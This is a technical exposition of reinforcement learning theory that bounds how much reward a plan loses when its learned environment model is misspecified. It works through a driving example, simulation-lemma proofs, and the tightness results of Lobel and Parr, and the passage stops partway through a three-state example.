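# How much a plan loses when its learned model cannot match the true environment: performance-gap bounds under misspecification

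## Planning in a learned model when no available model is correct

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent collects data, fits a model that predicts what follows each action, computes the best plan in that model and carries it out in the real environment. This works well when data are plentiful and one of the models the agent can choose from is correct, but often none of them is. For example, an engineer may choose a formula that leaves out some of the physics, or a table too coarse to separate situations that differ. The fitted model then stays wrong however much data the agent collects. Performance-gap bounds give an upper limit on the reward an agent loses by planning in such a model.

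*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild with Maximum Likelihood-based Model Transfer* (Eriksson, Tram and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that has trained one driving agent for the United States and another for the United Kingdom and now wants to drive in India. Starting from scratch would take a lot of time and data, so the company blends its American and British models, adjusts the blend to whatever Indian data it has, and plans in the result. Some of its knowledge carries over, since India drives on the left, as Britain does. But driver behaviour, rules and signs differ from country to country, and there may be no blend of American and British traffic that behaves like Indian traffic.

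### The decision problem

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. For the car, a state might include position, speed and the surrounding traffic, and the actions would be steering, braking and accelerating. The transition probability P(s' | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s' if the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the past affects the next state only through the current state and action. The reward r(s, a) is a number between 0 and 1, a restriction that loses no generality when there are finitely many states and actions (*Introductions*, RL Theory lecture notes, University of Alberta).

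The discount factor, gamma, is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by gamma^t, so later rewards count for less. An agent that earned the maximum reward of 1 at every step would collect 1 + gamma + gamma^2 + ... = 1/(1-gamma), the largest discounted total any agent can achieve. This number is also the *effective horizon*, a rough count of the future steps that matter. With gamma = 0.99, it is 100.

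The horizon 1/(1-gamma) is a rule of thumb, since at gamma = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still counts at 37% of its face value. RL Theory defines the horizon more strictly as the number of steps after which the remaining rewards add less than a chosen tolerance. For the same gamma and a tolerance of 1 (out of a possible 100), that is about 460 steps. The stricter horizon is longer only by a logarithmic factor, and the bounds use the simpler 1/(1-gamma). RL Theory also notes that discounting may not describe a real problem faithfully and is used partly because it keeps the mathematics simple.

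A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Its *value* from a state is the total discounted reward it collects on average, starting there. Value also depends on the MDP, so we write V(s; pi, M) for the value of policy pi from state s in the MDP M. A driving policy with a high value in one country's MDP may have a low value in another's. The optimal policy of an MDP has the highest value from every state, and *planning* means computing it.

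### Fitting a model and planning in it

The agent has to estimate the transition probabilities. With few states, it can do this by counting. The estimate given in the course notes *Certainty Equivalence* is the number of times action a in state s led to s', divided by the number of times the agent took a in s. If a car brakes on a certain kind of road 40 times and stops in time 30 times, the estimated probability of stopping in time is 0.75. The agent can estimate rewards too, but Eriksson and colleagues assume that all the countries share one reward function, so only the transitions differ between them. From here on, the agent knows the rewards.

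Given the estimates, which form a transition function P-hat, the agent can plan by *value iteration*. Szepesvari (2024) writes the algorithm out in a few lines of code. It starts by giving every state the value 0, and then sweeps through the states again and again with the update

new V(s) = max over a of ( r(s, a) + gamma × sum over s' of P-hat(s' | s, a) × old V(s') ).

The value of a state is the maximum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For example, if a stretch of open road yields a reward of 1 at every step and gamma = 0.9, its value is 1, 1.9 and 2.71 after the first three sweeps and climbs towards 10. After k sweeps, every state's value is within gamma^k/(1-gamma) of its limit, so 44 sweeps bring every value within 0.1. The agent then takes the action that attains the maximum in each state.

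This method is called certainty equivalence because the agent acts as if its estimates were certain. Stopping value iteration early adds a small error, which more computation removes. *Certainty Equivalence* keeps this error in a separate term. From here on, we assume the planner is exact, so any loss comes from the model.

### How a model class misses the truth

Counting quickly becomes impractical, because a state made up of 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion possible settings, and no car will visit them all. The agent therefore chooses from a restricted set of models, the *model class*, in which a few numbers determine all the transition probabilities. A class is *realisable* if it contains the true environment and *misspecified* if it does not. Much of the theory assumes realisability. For example, the first assumption in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted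 Regression* (2020) is that the unknown transition model belongs to a family available to the agent. *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes*, by Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues, attributes misspecification in robotics to limited knowledge of the domain or to a deliberate preference for a small model, which needs less data.

Such a class commonly arises from lumping states together. Suppose the company's driving model does not record whether the road is wet. The car stops in time with probability 0.95 on a dry road and 0.60 on a wet one, but the model must use the same probability for both. The best compromise is 0.775, which is off by 0.175 in each case, and any other choice is further off in one of them. More observations would help the company estimate the compromise more precisely, but they would not remove these errors.

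Another source of misspecification is a dynamics formula that is too simple. Joseph and colleagues stood a thin flat plate in a channel of flowing water and used a motorised cart to keep it pointing into the current. The water's forces on the plate are too complicated to write down exactly, so every usable formula is an approximation. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), commercial simulators also use simplified models of physical contact to keep computation fast, and they tend either to ignore turbulence or to replace it with simple random noise. For the company's car, a similar oversimplification would be a braking-distance formula with no term for worn tyres.

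The company's actual method, a mixture of existing simulators, fails in a different way. Eriksson and colleagues give each source model a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and average the models' transition probabilities accordingly. An equal mixture of America and Britain puts oncoming traffic on the left half of the time and on the right the other half, which matches no real road. Putting all the weight on Britain fixes the side of the road but makes every other detail British too. *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles* (2019) loosens the restriction by letting the weights differ between groups of states, so that junctions could follow one blend and motorways another. This enlarges the model class, but it still cannot produce behaviour that none of the source models contains.

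### Three MDPs and two errors

M*, M-bar and M-hat are MDPs with transition functions P*, P-bar and P-hat. M* is the true environment, which is Indian traffic in the example. M-bar is the best model in the class, the blend closest to Indian traffic. M-hat is the learned model, the blend the company learns from its data.

Eriksson and colleagues draw this as a map in which each source model is a point and the blends fill the region between the points. With two countries, the region is the line segment from America to Britain. India (M*) lies off the segment, M-bar is the point on the segment nearest to India, and M-hat is somewhere else on the segment. The distance from M-hat to M-bar is the *estimation error*, eps_est. It comes from having too little data, and it shrinks as data accumulate if the fitting method converges to M-bar (the most likely model and the nearest one can differ). The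 distance from M-bar to M* is the *realisability gap*, eps_real, which more data cannot reduce.

Distance here means L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities for each next state. A simplified version of the driving example, with invented figures, has only one uncertain event. The car waits to pull out at a junction, and an approaching driver either gives way or does not. In India, drivers give way with probability 0.7. The probability is 0.8 in the British model and 0.9 in the American model, so blends of the two can only produce values from 0.8 to 0.9. The company watches 20 encounters, happens to see 17 drivers give way, and fits a blend with probability 0.85.

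The L1 distance between the learned model and the truth is |0.85 - 0.7| + |0.15 - 0.3| = 0.3. (Some papers instead use half of this, 0.15, called the *total variation*.) The distance splits into an estimation error of 0.1, from 0.85 to 0.8, and a realisability gap of 0.2, from 0.8 to 0.7. With more encounters, the observed frequency settles at 0.7 and the fitted blend settles at 0.8.

A real model has many such distributions, one for each pair of a state and an action. The *total model error*, eps, is the largest L1 distance over all the pairs, and the two component errors use the same convention. *Certainty Equivalence* also measures model error this way. A single bad pair can make the total error large. If a driving model is nearly perfect on every road in India except at one junction, its total error is its error at that junction. The total error is at most eps_est + eps_real, and it is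 at least eps_real because M-bar is by definition as close to the truth as the class allows.

### Planning loss, and why it differs from prediction error

The company will compute the policy that is optimal in M-hat, call it pi-hat, and put it on Indian roads. How much value does it lose there, compared with pi*, the best policy for India? Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, call this quantity the *planning loss*. When the planner uses the true discount factor, it is

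planning loss = max over s of ( V(s; pi*, M*) - V(s; pi-hat, M*) ).

Both values are computed in M*, so the learned model affects the loss only through the policy it produces, not through the return the agent expected. Because the loss is a maximum over starting states, it applies to the worst one.

Suppose that gamma is 0.9 and that the car at the junction can either pull out or turn into a quiet side road. If it pulls out and the other driver gives way, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step. Otherwise it crashes and receives nothing more. The value of pulling out is therefore 9 times the probability that the other driver gives way. The side road is safe but slow and gives a reward of c at every later step, so its value is 9c. Pulling out is the best choice whenever the probability that the other driver gives way is greater than c.

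| Side-road reward c | Best choice in M* | Choice in M-bar | Choice in M-hat | Planning loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | pull out | pull out | pull out | 0 |
| 0.75 | side road | pull out | pull out | 0.45 |
| 0.82 | side road | side road | pull out | 1.08 |

The model error is 0.3 in every row. When c is 0.60, the error is harmless because the plan still makes the right choice. At 0.82 the error leads to a larger loss, but more data would fix it, since the plan changes once the fitted probability drops towards 0.8. At 0.75 the loss is smaller but permanent, because even the best blend has the car pull out into traffic. The company's forecast is wrong by the same amount in every row. It expects 0.85 × 9 = 7.65 from pulling out and gets 6.3, a shortfall of 1.35, whether or not a better action was available.

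A model's prediction error can therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent can plan with it. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid world in which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal, surrounded by distractions irrelevant to the task. They added noise to the predictions of otherwise perfect models. One model had noise only on the distractions, while another also had noise on the positions of the agent and the key. Their total prediction errors were within 1% of each other, but planning reached the goal 97% of the time with the first model and 37% with the second. Because Wang and colleagues designed the world so that they could choose where to place errors, the result shows that models with similar prediction error can differ greatly in planning performance, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

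Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, found a milder version in a model trained from images. The task was to push a block to a target position. One extra round of training cut the one-step prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Four more rounds cut the error by another 11%, but success rose only to 94.7%. Success from starting positions that were rare in the training data levelled off below 90%, so the plateau did not arise simply because the task had become too easy. Their tests could not resolve differences smaller than about four to seven percentage points, so they may have missed a small benefit.

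Both experiments track average errors, which can be small even when one crucial prediction is badly wrong. The largest L1 distance would reveal such an error, and if it is zero, the planning loss is zero too. Accuracy everywhere is therefore sufficient for good planning, but a model of finite capacity cannot achieve it, and *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making* (2026) observes that it is not necessary.

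## The bound and its proof

Eriksson and colleagues proved an upper limit on the planning loss that holds even when the model class does not contain the true environment. With rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is

planning loss ≤ 3 (eps_est + eps_real) / (1-gamma)^2.

The theorem first appeared in a 2023 preprint, whose appendix contains the full proof. The version published in 2024 has the same bound and constant, and only rewords the definition of the best model, which the theorem selects by maximum likelihood. Here, M-bar is still the nearest model in the class. If the class is realisable, eps_real is zero and only the estimation error remains.

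Eriksson and colleagues call their result comparable to earlier bounds, except that it separates the two errors. That separation is the useful part. The constant 3 is larger than it needs to be, and a more careful use of the same ideas gives

planning loss ≤ gamma (eps_est + eps_real) / (1-gamma)^2,

which is less than a third as large. The proof first adds the two errors together, then compares the value of a single policy in M* and M-hat, and finally compares the agent's plan with the best policy.

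### Adding the two errors

Fix a state s and an action a, and write L1(P, P') for the L1 distance between two next-state distributions. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through P-bar cannot be shorter than the direct route from P* to P-hat:

L1(P*, P-hat) ≤ L1(P*, P-bar) + L1(P-bar, P-hat) ≤ eps_real + eps_est.

This holds for every state-action pair, including the worst one, so eps ≤ eps_est + eps_real.

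At the junction from the driving example, the two sides are equal (0.3 = 0.1 + 0.2) because both errors overstate the probability that the other driver gives way. When there are more than two outcomes, the errors can partly cancel. Suppose the approaching driver gives way, hesitates or drives on with true probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the best model assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the learned model assigns 0.55, 0.35 and 0.1, both component errors are 0.2, but the total error is 0.3 rather than 0.4.

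The rest of the proof uses only eps. A wrong probability has the same effect whether it comes from too little data or from a model class that contains no better model. If the fitting method converges to M-bar, the bound falls to a limit of gamma eps_real/(1-gamma)^2 as data accumulate.

### One policy in two MDPs

The *simulation lemma* bounds the difference between any policy pi's value in M* and its value in M-hat. Jamieson's lecture *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, from a University of Washington course, derives the lemma from an exact identity.

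Let Q^pi(s, a) be the value in M* of taking action a in state s and following pi afterwards, and let V^pi(s) be the value of following pi from the start. Qhat^pi is the counterpart of Q^pi in M-hat. As in the value-iteration update, but with pi choosing every later action,

Q^pi = r + gamma P*^pi Q^pi.

Here Q^pi and r are vectors with one entry for each state-action pair. P*^pi is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one pair to another when pi chooses the actions. Solving for Q^pi gives (I - gamma P*^pi)^-1 r, where I is the identity matrix, and Qhat^pi has the same form with Phat^pi in place of P*^pi. The difference Q^pi - Qhat^pi is therefore

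(I - gamma P*^pi)^-1 r - (I - gamma Phat^pi)^-1 r

= (I - gamma Phat^pi)^-1 [(I - gamma Phat^pi) - (I - gamma P*^pi)] (I - gamma P*^pi)^-1 r

= gamma (I - gamma Phat^pi)^-1 (P*^pi - Phat^pi) Q^pi

= gamma (I - gamma Phat^pi)^-1 (P* - Phat) V^pi.

Every step so far is exact, including the last line, which holds because averaging Q^pi over pi's action at the next state gives V^pi at that state.

Each entry of the vector (P* - Phat) V^pi is the one-step error for a state-action pair, which is the average value of the next state under the true probabilities minus the average under the model's. The inverse matrix equals the sum I + gamma Phat^pi + gamma^2 (Phat^pi)^2 + ..., so it adds up the one-step errors along the trajectories that the model predicts and discounts each error according to when it occurs. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026)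 proves its result with a version of the identity that swaps the roles of the model and the true environment. That version adds up the errors along the trajectories of the true environment and takes the values from the model.

All values lie between 0 and 1/(1-gamma), so Jamieson bounds the one-step error by eps/(1-gamma), the L1 distance times the largest possible value. This bound is twice as large as necessary. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting the same number from every state's value lowers both averages equally and does not change their difference. If we subtract the midpoint of the range, every value is within 1/(2(1-gamma)) of zero, and the bound drops to eps/(2(1-gamma)).

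This trick is called centring. It works because an L1 distance of eps means that the model moves a total probability of eps/2 from some next states to others, which changes the average by at most eps/2 times the gap between the best and worst values.

The matrix sum supplies the rest. Each power of Phat^pi only takes averages of the one-step errors, so it cannot produce anything larger than the largest of them. The weights 1, gamma, gamma^2 and so on add up to 1/(1-gamma). Multiplying by the gamma in front of the identity gives the simulation lemma. For every state s and every policy pi,

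|V(s; pi, M*) - V(s; pi, M-hat)| ≤ gamma eps / (2 (1-gamma)^2).

One factor of 1/(1-gamma) therefore comes from the reward at stake in a single transition, since the agent can lose all its future reward by landing in the wrong state. The other is the effective number of transitions at which the model can be wrong. Gamma appears in the numerator because the agent collects its current reward before any transition takes place.

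*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) writes the bound as gamma eps Vmax/(2(1-gamma)), where Vmax is the largest possible value, so the two factors of the horizon stay visible. If the agent also has to learn the rewards, and no learned reward is off by more than eps_R, the bound grows by eps_R/(1-gamma). This term has only one factor of the horizon because an error in the reward does not change which state the agent reaches next.

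The junction shows the two factors separately. The model moves a probability of 0.15 from a crash, worth 0, to an open road, worth 10. The one-step error is therefore 1.5, or 1.35 after one step of discounting, which is exactly the error in the company's forecast. So the stake there is 10. But the simulation lemma gives 13.5, ten times the true figure, because it allows for an equally misjudged junction at every step of the drive, and the car meets only one.

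There is a shorter proof that avoids matrices. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reproduce it from course notes by Nan Jiang. Let D be the largest difference between the policy's values in the two MDPs. The difference at any state comes from a one-step error now, plus whatever difference remains at the next state, so

D ≤ gamma eps / (2(1-gamma)) + gamma D.

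Moving gamma D to the left and dividing by 1-gamma gives the same bound. With gamma = 0.9 and eps = 0.05, each step adds at most 0.225, and D is at most 2.25. Lobel and Parr object that this recursion adds more misplaced probability at every step, so the total can exceed 1. Their exact bound, which is not linear in eps, corrects for this.

### Two policies in one MDP

The simulation lemma compares one policy in two environments, whereas planning loss compares two policies in one environment. To get from one to the other, Lobel and Parr add and subtract the values that both policies have in the model. The loss from state s is then A + B + C, where

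A = V(s; pi*, M*) - V(s; pi*, M-hat),

B = V(s; pi*, M-hat) - V(s; pi-hat, M-hat),

C = V(s; pi-hat, M-hat) - V(s; pi-hat, M*).

A is the amount by which the model undervalues the best policy, and C is the amount by which it overvalues the agent's own plan. B compares the two policies inside the model. It is never positive, because pi-hat is optimal there. The simulation lemma limits A and C to gamma eps/(2(1-gamma)^2) each, so

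planning loss ≤ gamma eps / (1-gamma)^2 ≤ gamma (eps_est + eps_real) / (1-gamma)^2.

In the junction example with a side-road reward of 0.82, the best policy takes the side road, which is worth 7.38 in both MDPs, so A is 0. The plan is to pull out, which is worth 7.65 in the model and 6.3 in reality, so C is 1.35. B is 7.38 - 7.65 = -0.27. The sum is 1.08, the loss found earlier for this case. The model overestimates the plan's value by 1.35, but the agent loses 0.27 less than that because the plan was worth 0.27 more than the side road in the model.

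The lemma covers every policy at once because eps limits the error at every state-action pair. This matters because the agent chooses pi-hat by searching for high values in M-hat, which favours policies that the model overvalues. A guarantee for one policy fixed in advance would not cover the policy that the search selects.

A less direct proof gives a bound that is larger by a factor of the horizon, 1/(1-gamma). It uses another result from Jamieson: if an agent's estimates of the optimal action values are off by at most delta, and it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it loses at most 2 delta/(1-gamma). Here delta is at most gamma eps/(2(1-gamma)^2), because the optimal values in two MDPs differ by no more than some single policy's values differ between them. Substituting this into the first bound gives a maximum loss of gamma eps/(1-gamma)^3. With gamma = 0.9 and eps = 0.05,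 that is 45, compared with 4.5 from the direct proof.

The extra factor appears because the general result must hold for any set of wrong action values, including sets that no MDP could produce. The direct proof uses the fact that the estimates here are the optimal values of M-hat.

### Where the constant 3 comes from

The theorem's constant goes back to two lemmas by Even-Dar and Mansour, in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (2003). They wanted to shrink an MDP by merging similar states, and needed to know how well a plan made in the smaller MDP would work in the original. The lemmas also apply when no states are merged and only the probabilities differ.

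Their Lemma 3 is a simulation lemma. It bounds the difference between any policy's values in the two MDPs by eps Vmax/(1-gamma), which is eps/(1-gamma)^2 when rewards are at most 1. By Lemma 4, the optimal policy of the small MDP loses at most twice this amount in the original MDP, which is already a bound on planning loss.

Even-Dar and Mansour prove both lemmas with value iteration, starting from the model's values rather than from zero and running the updates in the true environment. The first sweep changes no value by more than eps Vmax. Each later sweep changes the values by at most gamma times as much as the one before, so no value moves by more than eps Vmax/(1-gamma) in total.

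If the updates follow the agent's plan, they converge to the plan's true values, which gives Lemma 3. If they take the best action in each state, they converge to the optimal values of the true environment. Both runs start from the same values, so their final values differ by at most 2 eps Vmax/(1-gamma), which gives Lemma 4.

Eriksson and colleagues quote Lemma 4 correctly in words, as a statement about how well a policy performs. The formula they print below it instead bounds the difference between the optimal values of the two MDPs by 2 eps/(1-gamma)^2. This bound is true, but the difference is at most half that, eps/(1-gamma)^2.

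Their proof then splits the planning loss into two parts. It bounds the difference between the optimal values of M* and M-hat using the restated Lemma 4, and the amount by which the model overvalues the plan using Lemma 3. The constants from these bounds, 2 and 1, add up to 3. But Lemma 4 already accounts for the overvalued plan, so the proof counts it twice. The theorem is correct, but using Lemma 4 in its original form would have given the constant 2 with no further work.

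The appendix also defines the distance between two MDPs incorrectly. The printed formula omits the absolute value signs and sums over starting states, so the positive and negative differences cancel and any two MDPs are at distance zero. The lemmas require the L1 distance for each state-action pair, and the argument holds once that replaces the printed formula.

Centring reduces the constant from 2 to 1. The last improvement, from 1 to gamma, depends on the agent knowing the rewards. Even-Dar and Mansour let the rewards differ by up to eps as well. The first sweep can then change a value by up to eps from the rewards and gamma eps/(1-gamma) from the transitions, which add up to eps/(1-gamma). When the rewards are known, only the transition term remains.

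### Why the error is an L1 distance

Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced the simulation lemma, using a different measure of error, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for their Explicit Explore or Exploit algorithm. The algorithm models only the states it has visited often enough to count as "known". From a known state, it uses this partial model to plan either for reward or for a quick route to an unknown state. They used the lemma to determine how accurate the estimates for a state had to be before the state could count as known.

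Kearns and Singh required every individual transition probability to be within some alpha of the truth. To keep the value of every policy accurate to within a target error, alpha must be of the order of

(target / (N T Gmax))^2,

where N is the number of states, T is the horizon and Gmax is the largest return possible in T steps.

The square comes from how Kearns and Singh handle rare transitions. An error of 0.001 barely changes a transition probability of 0.5 but can double one of 0.001. They therefore set aside all paths that include a transition with probability below a cut-off beta. In the true environment, these paths contribute at most beta N T Gmax to the return. On the remaining paths, the model's probability for each step is correct to within a factor of 1 ± alpha/beta, and these factors multiply over T steps. Lowering beta reduces the first source of error but increases the second,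 so they balance the two by setting beta to the square root of alpha.

With 100 states, gamma = 0.9 and a target error of 1, T is about 23, and alpha must be about a billionth or less. Under the linear lemma, an L1 error of 0.022 is small enough to meet the same target, which is 0.00022 per entry if the error is spread evenly over 100 next states.

According to Lobel and Parr, a 2003 paper by Kakade, Kearns and Langford replaced the entry-by-entry condition with one on whole distributions. Papers still tend to attribute the later form to Kearns and Singh, and they give it different constants. For example, *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) attributes to them the bound 2 gamma Rmax eps/(1-gamma)^2, where Rmax is the largest reward. This is twice the centred bound if eps is a total variation distance and four times the centred bound if eps is an L1 distance.

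Even-Dar and Mansour show that any bound based on the simpler measure, the largest error in any single entry, must also depend on the number of states. Their example starts in a state with two actions, one leading to state 2 and the other to state 3. From state 2 the agent moves to one of n middle states, each with probability 1/n, and from state 3 it moves in the same way to one of n other middle states. One group leads to a state that gives a reward of Rmax at every step, and the other leads to a state that gives no reward.

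Now suppose the model merges states 2 and 3. The probability of reaching any particular middle state is either 1/n or 0, so no transition probability is wrong by more than 1/n, or one in a million when each group has a million middle states. But the two actions look identical in the model, so the planner may pick either. If it picks the wrong one, the plan collects at most 6 in total, from small rewards along the way. The right one is worth at least gamma^3 Rmax/(1-gamma), which is about 970 when Rmax = 10 and gamma = 0.99. Both bounds hold however large n is.

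The L1 distance reveals the problem. The next-state distributions of states 2 and 3 do not overlap, so the distance between them is 2, the largest possible. Any distribution for the merged state must therefore be at least 1 away from one of them. A million tiny errors that all favour the same group of states add up to one very large error, which cannot be detected from the largest entry alone.

### The constants in numbers

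Suppose gamma = 0.9, eps_est = 0.02 and eps_real = 0.03, so eps is at most 0.05. No policy can be worth more than 10, so a bound of 10 or more is vacuous. The table gives each version of the bound for this case and the total error at which it becomes vacuous.

| Bound on planning loss | Value at gamma = 0.9, eps = 0.05 | Vacuous from eps = | At gamma = 0.9 | At gamma = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
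| 3 eps/(1-gamma)^2 | 15 | (1-gamma)/3 | 0.033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 eps/(1-gamma)^2 | 10 | (1-gamma)/2 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| gamma eps/(1-gamma)^2 | 4.5 | (1-gamma)/gamma | 0.111 | 0.0101 |

In this example, the bound with a constant of 3 or 2 allows the agent to lose everything, while the centred version limits the loss to 45% of the largest possible value. Unlimited data would remove eps_est and lower the three bounds to 9, 6 and 2.7, but the theorem as published would still only rule out losses above 90%.

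A better constant helps much less with long horizons. As a share of the largest possible value, the centred bound is gamma eps/(1-gamma), which still grows with the horizon. At gamma = 0.99, the bound becomes vacuous at an L1 error of about 0.01, which means the model misplaces half a percentage point of probability at each step. Few models fitted to real traffic would be that accurate in every state.

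The junction is far beyond all of these thresholds. Its error of 0.3 gives a bound of 27 at gamma = 0.9, even with the best of the three constants, but the planning loss there never exceeds 1.35, whatever the reward on the side road.

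## How errors compound over the horizon, and when the bound is attained

At the junction, the simulation lemma bounds the model's error in a policy's value at 13.5, although no policy there is worth more than 10. Lobel and Parr traced this looseness to the way the proof adds up misplaced probability, and replaced the lemma with a bound that two small MDPs attain exactly. They doubled the new bound to cover planning loss but did not show that any problem loses that much. A three-state example shows that the doubled bound can also be attained.

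### Misplacing more than all of the probability

Let q = eps/2, the most probability that the model can misplace in a single transition. The bound in the previous section's lemma is linear in eps because it adds q at every step, giving a total of tq after t steps. Weighting each step's total by gamma^t and summing gives gamma q/(1-gamma)^2, which is the lemma's bound.

As t grows, tq overstates the misplaced probability because it counts some of it more than once. With eps = 0.01, q is 0.005, so tq reaches 1, all of the probability, at step 200 and an impossible 2 at step 400. Probability misplaced at step 10 cannot be misplaced again at step 11. Only the probability still in the right place can be misplaced, and that amount shrinks with every step.

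| Step t | Misplaced by the linear count, tq | Most that can really be misplaced, 1-(1-q)^t | Discount at gamma = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.904 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.394 | 0.366 |
| 200 | 1.000 | 0.633 | 0.134 |
| 400 | 2.000 | 0.865 | 0.018 |

The two counts agree at first and then diverge, and at gamma = 0.99 the later steps still have enough weight to affect the bound. A crude fix is to cap the linear count at 1, as *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) does in a bound for a fixed number of steps. With these figures, the cap would lower the linear lemma's 49.5 to 42.9, while the right-hand count lowers it to 33.1.

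### What the two state distributions still share

Lobel and Parr prove the better count by tracking how much probability M* and M-hat still agree on. The *overlap* of two distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. At the junction, where the model has 0.85 and 0.15 in place of 0.7 and 0.3, the overlap is 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. In general, the overlap is 1 minus half the L1 distance, so every pair of true and learned next-state distributions has an overlap of at least 1-q.

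Now run one policy in both MDPs from the same state. Let p_t(s) and phat_t(s) be the probabilities of being in state s after t steps, and let m_t be the overlap of these two distributions. At the start m_0 = 1. One step later than t,

m_(t+1) ≥ sum over s of [ min(p_t(s), phat_t(s)) × sum over s' of min(P*(s' | s), P-hat(s' | s)) ] ≥ (1-q) m_t,

where the transition probabilities are those of the action the policy takes in s. The left-hand minimum is the probability that both MDPs place in s. Both then send at least 1-q of it to the same next states. Probability that the MDPs had placed in different states may also meet again by accident, but this can only raise the overlap, so the proof ignores it. Applying the inequality t times gives m_t ≥ (1-q)^t.

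The last step of the printed proof takes the maximum overlap over states where it needs the minimum. This is a slip of notation, since the proof then uses 1-q, which is the minimum. Lobel and Parr credit a similar argument to Jiang, Singh and Tewari, whose paper *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* is about agents that have an accurate model but plan over too short a horizon.

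### The exact bound for one policy

On the shared probability both MDPs pay the same reward. On the rest, one of them can pay at most 1 and the other at least 0. The expected rewards at time t therefore differ by no more than 1-(1-q)^t, and the discounted sum of these differences is

D = 1/(1-gamma) - 1/(1-gamma(1-q)).

No policy's value in M-hat can be further than D from its value in M*. The formula is easier to interpret in another form,

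D = 1/(1-gamma) × gamma q / (1-gamma+gamma q).

Discounting has the same effect on value as a probability of 1-gamma that the task ends after each step. If the model goes wrong with probability q at each transition, the fraction is the probability that it does so before the task ends. D is therefore the expected loss if the first misprediction before the task ends loses the agent the largest possible value, 1/(1-gamma), and later ones add nothing. With gamma = 0.99 and eps = 0.01, the fraction is 0.331 and D is 33.1.

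This form also shows that D grows roughly with the square of the horizon only while the horizon is short compared with 1/q, which is 200 steps here. In that range, a longer horizon raises both the reward at stake and the chance of a misprediction. Once a misprediction is almost certain, a longer horizon raises only the reward at stake. At gamma = 0.999, the linear lemma gives a bound of 4,995 on a quantity that cannot exceed 1,000, while D is 833.

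If the agent also has to learn the rewards, with errors of at most eps_R, Lobel and Parr obtain the bound 1/(1-gamma) - (1-eps_R)/(1-gamma(1-q)). Reward errors add to the bound only on the probability that the model and the true environment share, because the bound already assumes the maximum loss on the rest. In the running example, an eps_R of 0.1 adds 6.7 to the bound, compared with 10 under the linear lemma.

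Their example of tightness has two states. In M*, state 1 gives a reward of 1 at every step, state 2 gives no reward, and the agent never leaves the state it starts in. M-hat is the same except that the agent moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability q at each step. The value of state 1 is 1/(1-gamma) in M* and 1/(1-gamma(1-q)) in M-hat, and the difference is exactly D.

The model in this example behaves like the true environment with the discount factor reduced from gamma to gamma(1-q). An error of 0.01 lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.98505, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 67. The largest forecast error that a model error can cause for a single policy therefore equals the value that a policy earning the maximum reward at every step would lose from the extra discounting.

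The linear lemma is what remains of D when eps is very small. Expanding D in powers of q gives

D = gamma q/(1-gamma)^2 - gamma^2 q^2/(1-gamma)^3 + ...,

and the first term is the lemma. Since the two-state example attains D, no valid bound proportional to eps can have a smaller constant. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* cites this tightness as a reason to look for improvements in what the model is trained to do, instead of in the analysis. That is a fair reading when eps is well below 1-gamma. With larger errors the analysis still had a good deal to give, as the fall from 4,995 to 833 shows.

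D is also tighter than the linear bound for the junction, at 5.7 instead of 13.5 when gamma = 0.9 and eps = 0.3. It is still well above the company's actual error of 1.35 because, like the lemma, it allows for a misjudged junction at every step.

### A plan that loses twice as much

Planning loss is at most the amount by which the model undervalues the best policy plus the amount by which it overvalues the agent's plan. Each amount is at most D, so the loss is at most 2D. Lobel and Parr use this argument to extend their theorem to planning.

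It is not obvious that any plan loses the full 2D. For that to happen, the model would have to undervalue the best policy as much as possible, overvalue another policy as much as possible, and make the two look almost equal. The two-state example cannot show such a loss, because it offers no choice of action and its planning loss is therefore zero. The junction example does not show one either, because the model judged the safe side road correctly and was wrong only about pulling out.

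This example needs only three states and two actions. Every day a driver chooses between a main road (action a), which gives a reward of 1, and a back road (action b), which gives a reward of r. State s0 is an ordinary day. In state Z the car is wrecked and the reward is 0 forever. In state G the driver has found a perfect route and the reward is 1 forever.

| Action in s0 | Reward | What happens in M* | What happens in M-hat |
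|---|---|---|---|
| a, main road | 1 | stays in s0 | stays with probability 1-q, otherwise goes to Z |
| b, back road | r | stays with probability 1-q, otherwise goes to Z | stays with probability 1-q, otherwise goes to G |

The model assigns the risk of a wreck to the wrong road, and it predicts lucky discoveries on the back road where wrecks actually happen. Its L1 error is 2q = eps for each action. When eps = 0.01, each error concerns an event with probability q = 0.005, or one day in 200.

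The driver faces the same choice every ordinary day, so need only compare always taking the main road with always taking the back road. In the model, with gamma = 0.99, the main road is worth 1/(1-gamma(1-q)) = 66.9. The back road is worth 66.9 × (r + 0.495), where 0.495 is the discounted value of each day's chance of reaching G. The planner therefore picks the back road when r is above 0.505.

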